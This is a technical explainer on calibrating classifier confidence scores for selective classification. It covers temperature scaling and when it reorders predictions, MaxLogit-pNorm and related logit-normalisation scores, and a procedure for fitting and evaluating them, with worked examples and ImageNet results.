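Temperature scaling is usually the first correction people try, because it fits only one number and can't change the predicted class. It was meant to correct only the scale of the confidence scores. When there are three or more classes, and only then, it can also change the order of examples ranked by confidence, making the ranking better or worse.

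### The procedure and where it came from

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the networks of the time were more accurate than older ones but worse calibrated, and typically overconfident. They compared several remedies, and temperature scaling, the simplest, was often the best. It has three steps:

1. Run the trained network on a tuning set, which is a set of labelled examples kept out of training, and save the logits.
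2. Find the number T > 0, the temperature, that gives the lowest average negative log-likelihood when it divides every logit. The negative log-likelihood of an example is minus the logarithm of the softmax probability of its correct label.
3. From then on, divide the logits of every new input by T before the softmax, and use the resulting MSP as the confidence score.

The search for T takes a fraction of a second. A temperature above 1 lowers every MSP, which approaches 1/C for C classes as T grows. A temperature below 1 raises every MSP, which approaches 1 as T approaches zero unless two classes tie for the top.

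Temperature scaling is based on Platt scaling, which John Platt introduced in 1999 for two-class classifiers with a single output z. Platt scaling computes the probability of the positive class as 1/(1 + exp(−(az + b))) and fits a and b by maximum likelihood. Temperature scaling keeps the multiplier a, written as 1/T, and drops the shift b.

Dropping the shift makes the method safer, because the shift in Platt scaling can change both predictions and their order by confidence, even with two classes. Suppose two inputs have outputs of 2 and −2.5, so the classifier predicts "positive" for the first and "negative" for the second, with more confidence in the negative. A shift of b = 1 turns these into 3 and −1.5, so the positive prediction now has the higher confidence. The same shift turns an output of −0.5 into 0.5, which changes the predicted class from negative to positive.

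Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use of temperature scaling for calibration. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces it to 1958, when the statistician D. R. Cox used the same parameter to test forecasts of yes-or-no events. In today's terms, Cox took a fitted temperature below 1 to mean that the probabilities "do not vary enough", and one above 1 to mean that they vary too much. Temperature scaling is now an option in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library.

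Someone who has only the softmax outputs can still apply temperature scaling. Raising each probability to the power 1/T and dividing by the sum of the resulting values gives the same probabilities as dividing the logits by T before the softmax.

### Why the predicted class stays the same

Dividing all of an input's logits by the same positive temperature T doesn't change which logit is largest, so each input's predicted class stays the same, and so does overall accuracy.

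Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear correction that never changes which class has the largest logit. A general linear correction, which Guo and colleagues call matrix scaling, replaces the logit vector z with Wz + b, where W is a matrix and b a vector. If the largest entry must stay in the same place for every z, W can only multiply all the logits by one positive number and add a common amount to each, and b can only add another common amount. The softmax cancels anything added equally to all the logits, so only the multiplier, 1/T, affects the probabilities.

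A more flexible linear correction must therefore change the prediction for some logits. It also needs far more data. With 1,000 classes, matrix scaling has about a million parameters, and Guo and colleagues could not get it to converge on ImageNet.

### The MSP in terms of gaps

To see what happens to the order across inputs, it helps to rewrite the MSP. Let d_j be the gap between the largest logit and the logit of class j. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the exponential of the largest scaled logit gives

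MSP(T) = 1 / (1 + S(T)), where S(T) = Σ exp(−d_j / T)

and the sum runs over every class except the predicted one. A smaller S means a higher MSP, so ranking inputs by MSP is the same as ranking them by S, smallest first. Every term in S grows with T, so raising the temperature lowers the MSP of every input. But it lowers some faster than others, which is how the order can change.

With two classes there is only one gap, d, and the MSP is 1/(1 + exp(−d/T)), which rises with d at every temperature. Changing the temperature therefore never changes how inputs rank by MSP, so the risk-coverage curve and the AUROC don't change either. *Parametric Scaling Law of Tuning Bias in Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves a similar result for the probability of any given label, also with two classes.

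Temperature scaling preserves the order of the MSPs across inputs when there are two classes, such as whether or not to flag a post, but it can change that order when there are more, even though it preserves the order of the logits within each input. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), a study of reasoning models, states that scaling preserves the ranking "with two options". Other papers leave out this condition. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models that moderate content, argues that temperature scaling is monotone and so leaves the risk-coverage curve unchanged. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) makes the same argument about the order of pixels in an image, and reports the same AUROC before and after scaling.

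### A swap, worked through

Take a classifier with 1,000 classes and two inputs. For input A, the largest logit is 9, the second is 3 and the other 998 are all 1.5. For input B, the largest is 9, the second is 8 and the other 998 are all 0.

| Temperature | MSP of A | MSP of B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.041 | 0.079 | B |
| 1 | 0.643 | 0.671 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.9997 | 0.881 | A |

At T = 1, A's runner-up adds 0.002 to S, and its other 998 classes add 0.00055 each, or 0.552 in total. B's runner-up adds 0.368, and its other 998 classes add 0.123 in total. So S is 0.554 for A and 0.491 for B, and B ranks higher.

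Halving the temperature squares every term. The 998 small terms for A shrink to a total of 0.0003, while the one large term for B shrinks only to 0.135, so A's confidence is then well above B's. The order changes at a temperature of about 0.974, and A has the higher confidence at every temperature below that.

Which order is better depends on the errors the classifier makes. In B, the top two classes are almost equally likely, while in A, the alternatives to the top class are numerous but each very unlikely. If most errors are mix-ups between two similar classes, A is more likely to be right, and the lower temperature gives the better order.

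### What happens at very low and very high temperatures

The low-temperature behaviour follows from taking the runner-up's term out of the sum. If d₂ is the gap to the runner-up, then

S(T) = exp(−d₂ / T) × [1 + Σ exp(−(d_j − d₂) / T)]

where the sum now covers the classes below the runner-up. As T falls, every term in that sum shrinks towards zero, and the bracket approaches 1 if no other class ties with the runner-up. The order then depends only on d₂, the logit margin, which is the largest logit minus the second largest. Cattelan and Silva use this approximation to explain why low temperatures help some classifiers. The margins in the example are 6 for A and 1 for B.

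At very high temperatures, each exponential is close to 1 − d_j/T, so S is close to (C − 1) minus the sum of the gaps divided by T. The order then depends on the sum of all the gaps, in which the runner-up counts no more than any other class. This sum equals C times the difference between the largest logit and the mean logit. B's gaps add up to 8,983 and A's to 7,491, so B ranks higher.

As T approaches 0, the order of predictions by confidence depends only on the gap between the two highest logits, and as T grows very large, all the competing classes count equally. The ordinary MSP, with T = 1, falls between these extremes, at a point that depends on how large the network's logits are.

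The order can change more than once along the way, even with few classes. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with four classes and three images, whose softmax outputs at T = 1 are:

- Image A: 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05
- Image B: 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20
- Image C: 0.38, 0.30, 0.26 and 0.06

From most to least confident, the order is A, B, C at T = 1. At T = 3 it is A, C, B, and at T = 0.3 it is B, A, C. By the formula above, C overtakes A when T falls below about 0.26, which gives B, C, A, the order of the logit margins.

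Very low temperatures also cause a rounding problem. At T = 0.01, a logit margin of 0.17 is enough for an ordinary 32-bit computation to return an MSP of exactly 1, so most predictions on a real dataset would tie. Sorting by the logarithm of S avoids these ties. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* breaks ties by the difference between the logarithms of the two largest probabilities, which is the logit margin divided by T.

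### Changing only the final score

Many other corrections replace the finished confidence score with a function of that score alone. If the function is strictly increasing, like squaring a number between 0 and 1, it can't reorder predictions. Every threshold on the old score has a matching threshold on the new one that accepts the same inputs.

With two classes, temperature scaling is a function of this kind. It turns an MSP of p into

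p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

With three or more classes, the new MSP depends on how the other classes share the remaining probability as well as on the old MSP.

Histogram binning divides the range of scores into intervals and replaces every score in an interval with the accuracy of the tuning examples that fell there. If scores of 0.91 and 0.99 land in the same interval, they become equal, and a threshold has to accept both or neither. The method doesn't require higher intervals to get higher values, so with few tuning examples the order of two intervals can be reversed. Isotonic regression prevents reversals by fitting a step function that never goes down, but all the scores on one step still become equal.

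Rabanser and Papernot list both methods among those that preserve order and so leave selective accuracy unchanged. They later advise against histogram binning because it destroys the order within each bin. That advice is sound, but it means their earlier claim requires strictly increasing functions. The resulting ties make abstention harder because there is no longer a basis for choosing which of the tied predictions to drop first.

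### Two ways to choose the temperature

Guo and colleagues choose T by likelihood, a method that Cattelan and Silva call TS-NLL. Cattelan and Silva proposed an alternative, TS-AURC, which chooses T to minimize AURC on the tuning set. The two methods often give different temperatures because likelihood depends on the scale of the confidence scores, while AURC depends only on their order.

In terms of the gaps, the negative log-likelihood of one example is

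d_y / T + log(1 + S(T))

where d_y is the gap between the largest logit and the logit of the correct label. It is zero when the prediction is right. Lowering T shrinks the logarithm for every example but increases d_y/T for every error. A confident error, with a large d_y, becomes very costly at low temperatures, and this stops the fitted T from falling too far.

Mattei and Loureiro show that the average loss is a convex function of 1/T, with a single minimum as long as the tuning set contains at least one error. At that minimum, the average loss equals the expected loss if the labels were drawn at random from the scaled probabilities. This condition concerns averages over the whole tuning set, so it can hold whether or not the errors rank below the correct predictions in confidence.

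Unlike likelihood, AURC changes only at temperatures where a correct prediction and a wrong one swap places. It is flat between those temperatures, so gradient descent can't minimize it. Cattelan and Silva instead tried every value from 0.01 to 3 in steps of 0.01, and the best was generally between 0 and 1. With two classes, AURC is the same at every temperature, although likelihood still has a definite best temperature.

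Inputs A and B show how much it can matter whether the temperature is chosen by likelihood or by AURC. Suppose half of a tuning set has logits like A's and half has logits like B's. The classifier is right on 60% of the A-type inputs, and the correct label for the rest is one of the 998 unlikely classes. It is right on 40% of the B-type inputs, and the runner-up is correct for the rest. AURC is lowest at any temperature below 0.974, where the more accurate A-type predictions rank first. Likelihood is highest at T = 0.997, which is almost no correction and leaves the B-type predictions ranked first. If the system answers half of the inputs, 60% of its answers are wrong with the temperature chosen by likelihood and 40% with the one chosen by AURC.

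The same thing happens in real classifiers. For EfficientNet-V2-XL, Cattelan and Silva measured a NAURC of 0.440 with the plain MSP, 0.351 with T chosen by likelihood, and 0.196 with T chosen by AURC. Using the logit margin as the score gave almost the same result, 0.194, as one would expect if the best temperature is low.

Choosing the temperature by AURC also ensures that, with unlimited tuning data, the result is no worse than the plain MSP, as long as the search includes T = 1, which is the MSP itself. Choosing by likelihood doesn't ensure this, because a temperature can improve the likelihood while worsening the order of the predictions.

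Both methods fail when the tuning set contains no errors. AURC is then zero at every temperature, and the likelihood keeps improving as T approaches zero. Mattei and Loureiro suggest preventing this by requiring T to be at least 1, so that scaling can never raise confidence. Although this is sensible for calibration, it works poorly for ranking because the temperatures that improve the order are mostly below 1.

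### How much reordering happens in practice

Researchers disagree about whether temperature scaling is worth using for selective classification. Galil and colleagues recommend it. They fitted the temperature by likelihood for each of their 523 ImageNet classifiers, using 5,000 images for fitting and 45,000 for testing. AUROC improved for most classifiers. Those that improved tended to have fitted temperatures below 1, and those with temperatures above 1 tended to get worse.

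Temperature scaling closed most of the gap between the worst families of networks and the mediocre ones, but the ranking of the families stayed much the same. ECE got worse for some classifiers, which is possible because the fit minimizes negative log-likelihood, not ECE. The fitted temperature did not predict which classifiers these would be.

Rabanser and Papernot accept that temperature scaling can reorder predictions, but argue that it can affect only a vanishingly small subset of inputs, too few to matter much. For two inputs to swap, their S curves must cross. They reason that because both curves are smooth and rise with T, any crossings occur only at isolated temperatures and only when the logits are "finely tuned".

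This conclusion doesn't follow. Two predictions have equal scores only at an isolated temperature, but past that temperature they stay swapped until their curves of score against temperature cross again. In Rabanser and Papernot's own example, one input has logits of −2, −3 and −3 and the other has 0, −0.1 and −3. Their curves cross at a temperature of about 1.72, and the order stays reversed at every higher temperature. So a pair swaps if its curves cross once anywhere between 1 and the fitted temperature.

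Cattelan and Silva's results for EfficientNet-V2-XL show how common such crossings can be. Choosing T by AURC raised the AUROC from 0.773 to 0.861. Since the predictions didn't change, the gain can only come from correct and wrong predictions swapping places. The 45,000 test images give about 250 million pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction, and at least 22 million of those pairs must have swapped.

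But for VGG16, Cattelan and Silva found an AUROC of 0.866 both with the plain MSP and with T chosen by AURC, and 0.865 with T chosen by likelihood. Rabanser and Papernot likewise found that temperature scaling had little effect on selective classification in their CIFAR-100 tests. They are right that the benefit is often small, but their argument about isolated temperatures doesn't explain why.

Suppose two predictions have an MSP of 0.65 at T = 1. In the first, one other class has nearly all of the remaining 0.35. In the second, the other classes share it equally. The table shows how temperature scaling affects each prediction.

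| Number of classes | T = 0.5, single rival | T = 0.5, shared equally | T = 2, single rival | T = 2, shared equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.577 | 0.577 |
| 3 | 0.775 | 0.873 | 0.577 | 0.491 |
| 10 | 0.775 | 0.969 | 0.577 | 0.312 |
| 1,000 | 0.775 | 0.9997 | 0.577 | 0.041 |

Lowering the temperature moves predictions with a single strong rival class down the ranking, and raising it moves them up. With more classes, two predictions with the same MSP can end up further apart. If predictions with a strong rival are the most likely to be wrong, this reordering would explain why Galil and colleagues found gains mostly at temperatures below 1 and losses mostly at temperatures above 1.

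Reordering matters only when the classifier has many classes, the fitted temperature is far from 1, and the remaining probability is spread very differently from one input to another. Underconfident networks with many classes are good candidates because they can give a lot of probability to classes that have almost no chance of being right. In EfficientNet-B3, Cattelan and Silva found that the classes ranked 100th and below together added about twice as much to S as the runner-up did before temperature scaling, but only 0.005 times as much afterward.

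Label smoothing encourages a network to give some probability to every wrong class, because its targets do so even when the image is clear. A score that counts this probability partly measures how well the network learned the smoothed target for each input, which differs from how likely the prediction is to be wrong.

Rabanser and Papernot's pessimism about temperature scaling is justified for classifiers that have few classes or a fitted temperature close to 1. It is also justified when the runner-up class already accounts for most of S on nearly every input, because the MSP then ranks predictions in almost the same order as the logit margin does.

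A low temperature can make the confidence score worse, even with many classes. For VGG16, the logit margin has a NAURC of 0.205, worse than the 0.184 of the plain MSP. The lower-ranked classes contain useful information about that network's errors, which a very low temperature discards.

Ranking a few thousand unlabelled inputs by MSP and again by logit margin can show whether lowering the temperature is likely to reorder them. If the two rankings are nearly the same, a lower temperature probably won't change the order much. If they differ a lot, it can, and labelled examples are needed to tell whether the new order is better.

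## Scores computed from normalised logits

Lowering the temperature removes the influence of the many unlikely classes, but it also reduces the influence of close rivals, and one temperature has to suit every input. Cattelan and Silva proposed MaxLogit-pNorm, a confidence score computed from the logits without the softmax. Like temperature scaling, it has one parameter to fit and leaves every prediction unchanged.

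### The algorithm

For an input with logits z₁ to z_C:

1. Subtract the mean logit from every logit, which gives the centred logits c₁ to c_C.
2. Compute their p-norm, (|c₁|^p + … + |c_C|^p)^(1/p), using the same p for every input.
3. Divide the largest centred logit by this norm. The result is the confidence score.

In the earlier example with 1,000 classes, input A had one logit of 9, one of 3 and 998 of 1.5, and input B had one of 9, one of 8 and 998 of 0. The raw maximum logit can't separate them, since it is 9 for both. A's mean logit is 1.509, so its centred logits are 7.491, 1.491 and 998 of −0.009. With p = 5, the norm is barely larger than 7.491, and the score is about 0.9999. B's centred logits are 8.983, 7.983 and 998 of −0.017. The second-largest logit raises the norm to 9.811, so the score is 0.916. A now ranks above B, whereas the ordinary MSP ranks B first.

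A score of 0.916 doesn't mean a 91.6% chance of being right. The number is only good for ranking.

Multiplying all of an input's logits by the same positive number doesn't change its score, because the norm scales by the same factor. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 and logits of 20, 10 and 0 both score 0.871 with p = 5, although their MSPs are 0.67 and 0.99995.

With only two classes, the size is all there is. If the gap between the logits is d, the centred logits are d/2 and −d/2, and the score is

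(d/2) / (2 × (d/2)^p)^(1/p) = 2^(−1/p)

This value is the same for every input, so MaxLogit-pNorm is useless for a two-class classifier. With three classes it depends only on the ratio of the two gaps below the largest logit, which is still a severe loss of information. The loss matters less as the number of classes grows. Xia and colleagues got good results with MaxLogit-pNorm on datasets with 19, 100 and 1,000 classes.

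### What p does

Dividing the top and bottom of the score by the largest centred logit, c_max, makes the role of p easier to see:

score = (1 + R)^(−1/p), where R = Σ (|c_j| / c_max)^p

The sum runs over every class except the predicted one, and a smaller R means a higher score. R therefore plays the same role as S(T) does for the MSP. Each class contributes a fraction raised to the power p, and increasing p shrinks small fractions much faster than large ones.

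| p | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.417 | 0.265 |
| 2 | 0.980 | 0.747 |
| 5 | 0.9999 | 0.916 |
| 10 | 1.0000 | 0.974 |

All scores approach 1 as p grows, so scores computed with different values of p can't be compared. At a very high p, only the largest fraction in R matters. That fraction usually belongs to the runner-up class, and the order of the scores then depends on the ratio of the second-largest centred logit to the largest.

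*MARS* (2026) uses a similar ratio in language models, for a technique in which a large model checks words drafted by a smaller one. It divides the second-largest raw logit by the largest. For a given ratio, the gap between the two logits grows with the largest logit. The same is true of MaxLogit-pNorm at high p, which, unlike *MARS*, centres the logits.

A low p has the opposite problem, because many small contributions can outweigh the few that matter. The problem doesn't show up in A and B because their 998 unlikely classes all have the same logit, which centring brings almost exactly to zero. Real logits are spread out. Suppose the largest centred logit is 9 and the 998 unlikely ones follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table shows what the largest logit and the 998 unlikely ones combined would each contribute to the sum inside the norm.

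| p | Largest logit | 998 unlikely classes together |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81 | about 1,000 |
| 3 | 729 | about 1,600 |
| 5 | 59,049 | about 6,400 |
| 8 | 43,046,721 | about 105,000 |

At p = 2, the norm is the ordinary Euclidean length and mostly measures how widely the logits of the unlikely classes are spread. At p = 5, those logits add about a tenth as much as the largest logit, and at p = 8 they add almost nothing.

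This agrees with Cattelan and Silva's results on 84 ImageNet classifiers. When they used the same p for every classifier, higher values gave a much larger gain than p = 2, and choosing p separately for each classifier did better still. Xia and colleagues searched the whole numbers from 1 to 8 and found that 5 worked best for a ResNet-50 trained with a smoothing level of 0.2. The best p presumably also depends on the number of classes, since fewer unlikely classes need less suppression.

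Because the norm uses absolute values, a class with a centred logit of −4 lowers the score as much as a rival at +4, despite its very low predicted probability. With 1,000 classes this rarely matters, because the largest positive logits usually dominate the norm. With ten classes it might, so the lowest centred logits are worth checking. Xia and colleagues mention subtracting the smallest logit instead of the mean, which would leave no negative values, but they didn't test it.

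### Why the logits need centring

Adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change the softmax output, so nothing in ordinary training forces the logits to average zero. Two networks can give identical probabilities for every input even if every logit in one is 10 higher than in the other. Without centring, these networks would get different normalised scores.

Without the centring step, A and B score 0.975 and 0.915 at p = 5, so A still ranks first. But if every logit is 10 higher, the scores become 0.414 and 0.473 and B ranks first, even though the MSPs are unchanged. The 998 unlikely classes now have logits of 11.5 for A and 10 for B, large enough that their fifth powers add substantially to the norm.

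An offset can come from the bias of the network's last layer. It can also come from software that returns log-probabilities instead of logits, which makes every value negative or zero. Subtracting the mean removes the offset in both cases.

In practice, most classifiers don't need centring. Cattelan and Silva compared the score with and without it, and it made no difference for the vast majority of their models. Xia and colleagues measured an average mean logit of only 0.003 in the ResNet-50 with smoothing of 0.2. There is still no good reason to skip centring, because it takes almost no computation and without it the score depends on an arbitrary constant.

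*One Score, Two Decisions* shows that an offset shared by all candidates can stop a raw top score from identifying correct answers. On very rare diseases, Exomiser, a tool that ranks genes from a patient's symptoms, put the right answer first in 13.3% of cases, but its top score did not help identify those cases. The margin between the top two scores cancels the shared offset, and the tenth of cases selected by this margin had 29.0% accuracy. Subtracting the mean score from the largest score also cancels the offset.

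The offset is sometimes useful. The same paper found that, in document retrieval, the general level of the scores helped to show whether any candidate fitted the query, and the margin was the worst of three signals for that purpose. Centring is right for judging whether the top answer is correct, but it can discard useful information if the system must also detect inputs that belong to none of its classes.

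### Starting from probabilities

Someone who has only the softmax outputs s₁ to s_C can still compute the score. The logarithm of each output equals the logit minus a constant that is the same for all classes, and centring removes the constant:

c_k = log s_k − (log s₁ + … + log s_C) / C

For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give softmax outputs whose logarithms are about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, with a mean of −1.41. Subtracting the mean gives 1, 0 and −1, the same as centring the logits directly.

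A probability stored as zero has no logarithm. *Counterfactual Fragility Certificates* (2026) deals with this for random forests and boosted trees, which output probabilities and have no logits. It raises very small probabilities to a minimum value, rescales all the probabilities to sum to one, and then takes centred logarithms.

The choice of minimum can change the score a lot. Suppose a file stores A's probabilities to three decimals, so the 998 unlikely classes all appear as 0.000. With p = 5, replacing the zeros with 10⁻⁴ gives A a score of 0.999, but replacing them with 10⁻¹² gives 0.949. Saving the logits, or at least the probabilities at full precision, is much better.

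### What changes when the exponential goes

MaxLogit-pNorm looks unlike the MSP, but Cattelan and Silva show that the two are close relatives. Write p for 1/T. The MSP at temperature T is then

exp(z_max / T) / Σ_k exp(z_k / T) = exp(z_max)^p / Σ_k exp(z_k)^p

where the sums run over all classes. Taking the p-th root doesn't change the order of the inputs, and it leaves

exp(z_max) / (Σ_k exp(z_k)^p)^(1/p)

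Temperature scaling already ranks predictions by a normalised score, the largest exponentiated logit divided by the p-norm of all the exponentiated logits. A temperature of 0.5 corresponds to p = 2. MaxLogit-pNorm uses the same ratio but centres the logits and does not exponentiate them.

Cattelan and Silva argue that this helps because it reduces the influence of the lower-ranked logits, which together can outweigh the runner-up in an underconfident network. The next table shows how much the other classes add to S or R for the two inputs.

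| Score | A: runner-up | A: other 998 | B: runner-up | B: other 998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, T = 1 | 0.002 | 0.552 | 0.368 | 0.123 |
| MSP, T = 0.5 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 0.135 | 0.00002 |
| MaxLogit-pNorm, p = 5 | 0.0003 | almost 0 | 0.554 | almost 0 |

Halving the temperature shrinks the contributions of both B's close rival and the unlikely classes. MaxLogit-pNorm eliminates the unlikely classes' contributions and raises the rival's to 0.554. No single temperature can do both, because changing T moves every term in S in the same direction.

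This is possible because of the formula for R. A class whose centred logit is above zero and d below the largest contributes (1 − d/c_max)^p. For a close rival, this is roughly exp(−p × d/c_max), the amount it would add to S at a temperature of c_max/p. That temperature is about 1.8 for B, so the rival contributes more than it does at T = 1. For a class near the mean logit, d is close to c_max and the contribution is close to zero. The exponential would still give each such class a small amount, which adds up over 998 classes.

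Discarding the unlikely classes only helps if they carry little information about errors, which doesn't seem to be the case for VGG16. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) gives conditions under which the MSP is an optimal score, and shows that the logit margin is also optimal if the classes below the runner-up together hold far less probability than the runner-up. In that case, discarding those classes gains nothing.

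### Extra information in the largest logit

Xia and colleagues offer a different explanation. After training with label smoothing, errors tend to have larger maximum logits than correct predictions with the same MSP, so a score that decreases as the maximum logit increases, at a given MSP, ranks those errors lower.

They prove that when the logits are all positive and not all equal, and p is at least 1, adding the same positive constant to every logit strictly lowers the normalised score (the ratio of the largest logit to the p-norm) without changing the softmax outputs.

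The reason is that adding a constant raises the smaller logits by a larger proportion. For logits of 3, 2 and 1, the second is two-thirds of the first. Adding 10 to each makes them 13, 12 and 11, which raises that ratio to twelve-thirteenths. With p = 5 and no centring, the score falls from 0.975 to 0.862, while the MSP remains 0.665.

This result doesn't apply directly to MaxLogit-pNorm, because centred logits sum to zero and so can't all be positive. Centring also cancels the added constant, so both sets of logits in the example become 1, 0 and −1, and both score 0.871. A response to a constant added to every logit therefore can't explain why the centred score works.

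Xia and colleagues partly answer the positivity problem. In their smoothed ResNet-50, the largest logits, fewer than ten of them, were positive and dominated both the softmax and the fifth powers. They therefore also consider raising only the top few logits while the rest stay fixed, which is closer to how logits vary between real images. Centring doesn't cancel this change. The table starts from B and raises its top two logits together, leaving the other 998 at zero.

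| Top two logits | MSP | MaxLogit-pNorm, p = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 8 | 0.671 | 0.916 |
| 12 and 11 | 0.728 | 0.905 |
| 15 and 14 | 0.731 | 0.898 |

The MSP rises and the normalised score falls. The proof doesn't cover this case, but measurements on the smoothed ResNet-50 suggest the same result. Xia and colleagues grouped ImageNet predictions with similar MSPs, and in almost every group the normalised score fell as the maximum logit rose.

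They then applied the score to the networks they had trained with and without smoothing. They chose p by AURC on 10,000 ImageNet images and tested on the other 40,000. The score greatly improved the smoothed networks at low coverage, bringing the vision transformer close to its unsmoothed counterpart. The same happened with DeepLabV3+ on street scenes, and a DenseNet on CIFAR-100 also improved. The score doesn't change the predictions, so a smoothed network can keep its small gain in accuracy and recover most of its lost ability to rank predictions by confidence.

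Normalisation made little difference to the networks trained without smoothing. Their correct and wrong predictions with the same MSP had similar maximum logits, so lowering the score of predictions with a large maximum logit penalised both groups about equally. The explanation therefore accounts for the failures of normalisation as well as its successes.

Normalisation doesn't always help, even for networks trained with smoothing. It can do little about an error whose logits look like those of a correct prediction. In one street scene, a large patch of wrongly labelled pixels kept its high confidence after normalisation. The network trained without smoothing was also confident about much of the same patch.

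### How the two explanations fit together

Xia and colleagues' objection to the underconfidence account also applies here, because Cattelan and Silva never connect the lower-ranked logits to a difference between correct and wrong predictions. But the two explanations are more similar than this objection suggests.

Two predictions with the same MSP have the same S, the combined contribution of all classes except the top one. If one prediction's largest logit is much further above the mean, its typical class is further below the top and contributes less, so the classes closest to the top must contribute more. At a given MSP, a large centred maximum logit therefore usually goes with a strong competing class, while a small one usually means the remaining probability is spread over many unlikely classes.

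A and B have similar MSPs, 0.643 and 0.671, but B's largest logit is 9.0 above its mean and A's is 7.5. Cattelan and Silva's explanation is that the MSP underrates A because it counts too many unlikely classes. Xia and colleagues' is that the MSP overrates B because it ignores the height of B's largest logit. Both describe the same swap in the order of A and B. Label smoothing is another reason to expect predictions like B to be wrong more often.

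The relation is loose when a classifier has few classes or a very uneven spread of logits, and then one explanation can hold without the other. Comparing MaxLogit-pNorm with the logit margin on labelled data gives some idea of which effect matters. The margin ignores the unlikely classes, but it doesn't divide by the size of the largest logit. For EfficientNet-V2-XL, switching from the MSP to the margin more than halves NAURC, so ignoring the unlikely classes seems to be enough for most of the repair. If MaxLogit-pNorm clearly beats the margin on another classifier, the relative size of the largest logit probably matters there too.

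Such a comparison needs labels. *One Score, Two Decisions* proves this for the choice between the top score and the margin by constructing two situations with identical scores and accuracy. In one, the margin selects only correct answers at 50% coverage, while the top score does no better than chance. In the other, the results are reversed. The same problem arises with normalisation.

### Keeping the softmax: MSP-pNorm

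Cattelan and Silva also tested MSP-pNorm, which normalises the logits before applying the softmax. It divides every centred logit by τ times the p-norm, where τ is a second number to fit, and takes the largest softmax output as the score. This amounts to temperature scaling with a different temperature for each input, set by the size of that input's logits.

MaxLogit-pNorm is a limiting case of MSP-pNorm. When τ is very high, MSP-pNorm ranks inputs by how far their largest normalised logit lies above the mean, which gives the same order as MaxLogit-pNorm. When τ is very low, MSP-pNorm ranks them by the logit margin divided by the norm.

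The additional parameter, τ, makes MSP-pNorm more flexible, but fitting it takes more data. Cattelan and Silva found that MSP-pNorm's gain shrank when they had only 1,000 tuning images. MaxLogit-pNorm has no τ to fit, so it is the better first choice when labelled examples are scarce.

### Normalising during training, and other norms

Normalising the logits began as a training method. In 2022, Wei and colleagues proposed LogitNorm, which divides the logits by their Euclidean length inside the training loss:

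L = −log softmax_y(z / (τ‖z‖₂))

Here y is the correct label and τ is a fixed temperature. The normalisation was meant to stop a network from reducing its loss simply by making its logits larger, which leads to overconfidence. Cattelan and Silva adopted the idea but applied it to networks that were already trained and allowed norms other than p = 2. They found that it helped mainly when the network was underconfident.

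Unlike the similarly named MaxLogit-pNorm, LogitNorm requires retraining, and the resulting classifier may be less accurate. *MaxSup* (2025) reports an ImageNet accuracy of 74.32% for a ResNet-50 trained with logit normalisation at its default settings, compared with 76.91% for one trained with label smoothing. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) reports that LogitNorm can also cause feature collapse, in which the network's internal features lose much of their variety. MaxLogit-pNorm can't cause either problem because it doesn't change the weights.

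*SmoothOperator* (2026) describes PostMax, which divides the maximum logit by the length of the feature vector (the input to the network's last layer) instead of by the size of the logits. PostMax is meant for recognizing inputs from classes that the network never saw in training. In large models, such inputs tend to have longer feature vectors. How well a score does at that task is a poor guide to how well it ranks errors. Xia and colleagues tested the energy score, log Σ exp(z_k), which is popular for detecting unfamiliar inputs, and found it much worse than the plain MSP at separating a classifier's correct predictions from its mistakes.

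## Fitting the correction and deciding whether to keep it

Temperature scaling and MaxLogit-pNorm each have a single number to fit, and fitting it takes little time once the logits are on disk. Deciding whether the fitted score is better than the MSP takes more care. For almost a third of the ImageNet classifiers that Cattelan and Silva tested, nothing they tried was clearly better than the MSP.

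### The procedure

1. Take labelled examples that the classifier did not train on, and divide them into a tuning set, a threshold set and a test set.
2. Run the classifier on all three, save the logits, and record which predictions are right. Do the later calculations in double precision, as Xia and colleagues did, to limit rounding errors.
3. Compute the AURC of the MSP on the tuning set. This is the baseline.
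4. Compute the AURC of MaxLogit-pNorm on the same examples for every whole number p from 0 to 10, and pick the best p. For temperature scaling, try every T from 0.01 to 3 in steps of 0.01.
5. Convert the baseline and the best result to NAURC. Adopt the new score if it is better by more than 0.01, and otherwise keep the MSP.
6. Choose the confidence threshold on the threshold set, with an allowance for chance.
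7. Measure coverage and selective risk on the test set once, and change nothing afterwards.

Both grids come from Cattelan and Silva. Setting p to 0 effectively turns off the normalisation. Values above 10 are unnecessary because the norm quickly approaches the largest absolute logit as p grows.

The three sets have to be separate because a setting chosen for its results on some examples will usually do a little worse on new ones. Gogulapati divided the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images before training began, using 45,000 to train the network, 2,000 to choose which version of it to keep, two sets of 1,000 to fit the confidence scores, and the last 1,000 to set the thresholds. The 10,000 official test images were used only for the final evaluation.

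### Results on 84 ImageNet classifiers

Cattelan and Silva tested all the ImageNet classifiers in Torchvision and some from timm, including ones that Galil and colleagues had singled out. They randomly split the 50,000 ImageNet validation images into 5,000 for tuning and 45,000 for testing, and repeated the experiment for ten such splits. The table gives the NAURC for two of the classifiers and the average improvement over the MSP for all 84.

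| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 | Average gain, 84 classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.440 | 0.184 | – |
| Temperature fitted to likelihood (TS-NLL) | 0.351 | 0.185 | 0.037 |
| Temperature fitted to AURC (TS-AURC) | 0.196 | 0.184 | 0.058 |
| Logit margin | 0.194 | 0.205 | 0.055 |
| MSP-pNorm | 0.173 | 0.184 | 0.068 |
| MaxLogit-pNorm | 0.169 | 0.202 | 0.069 |

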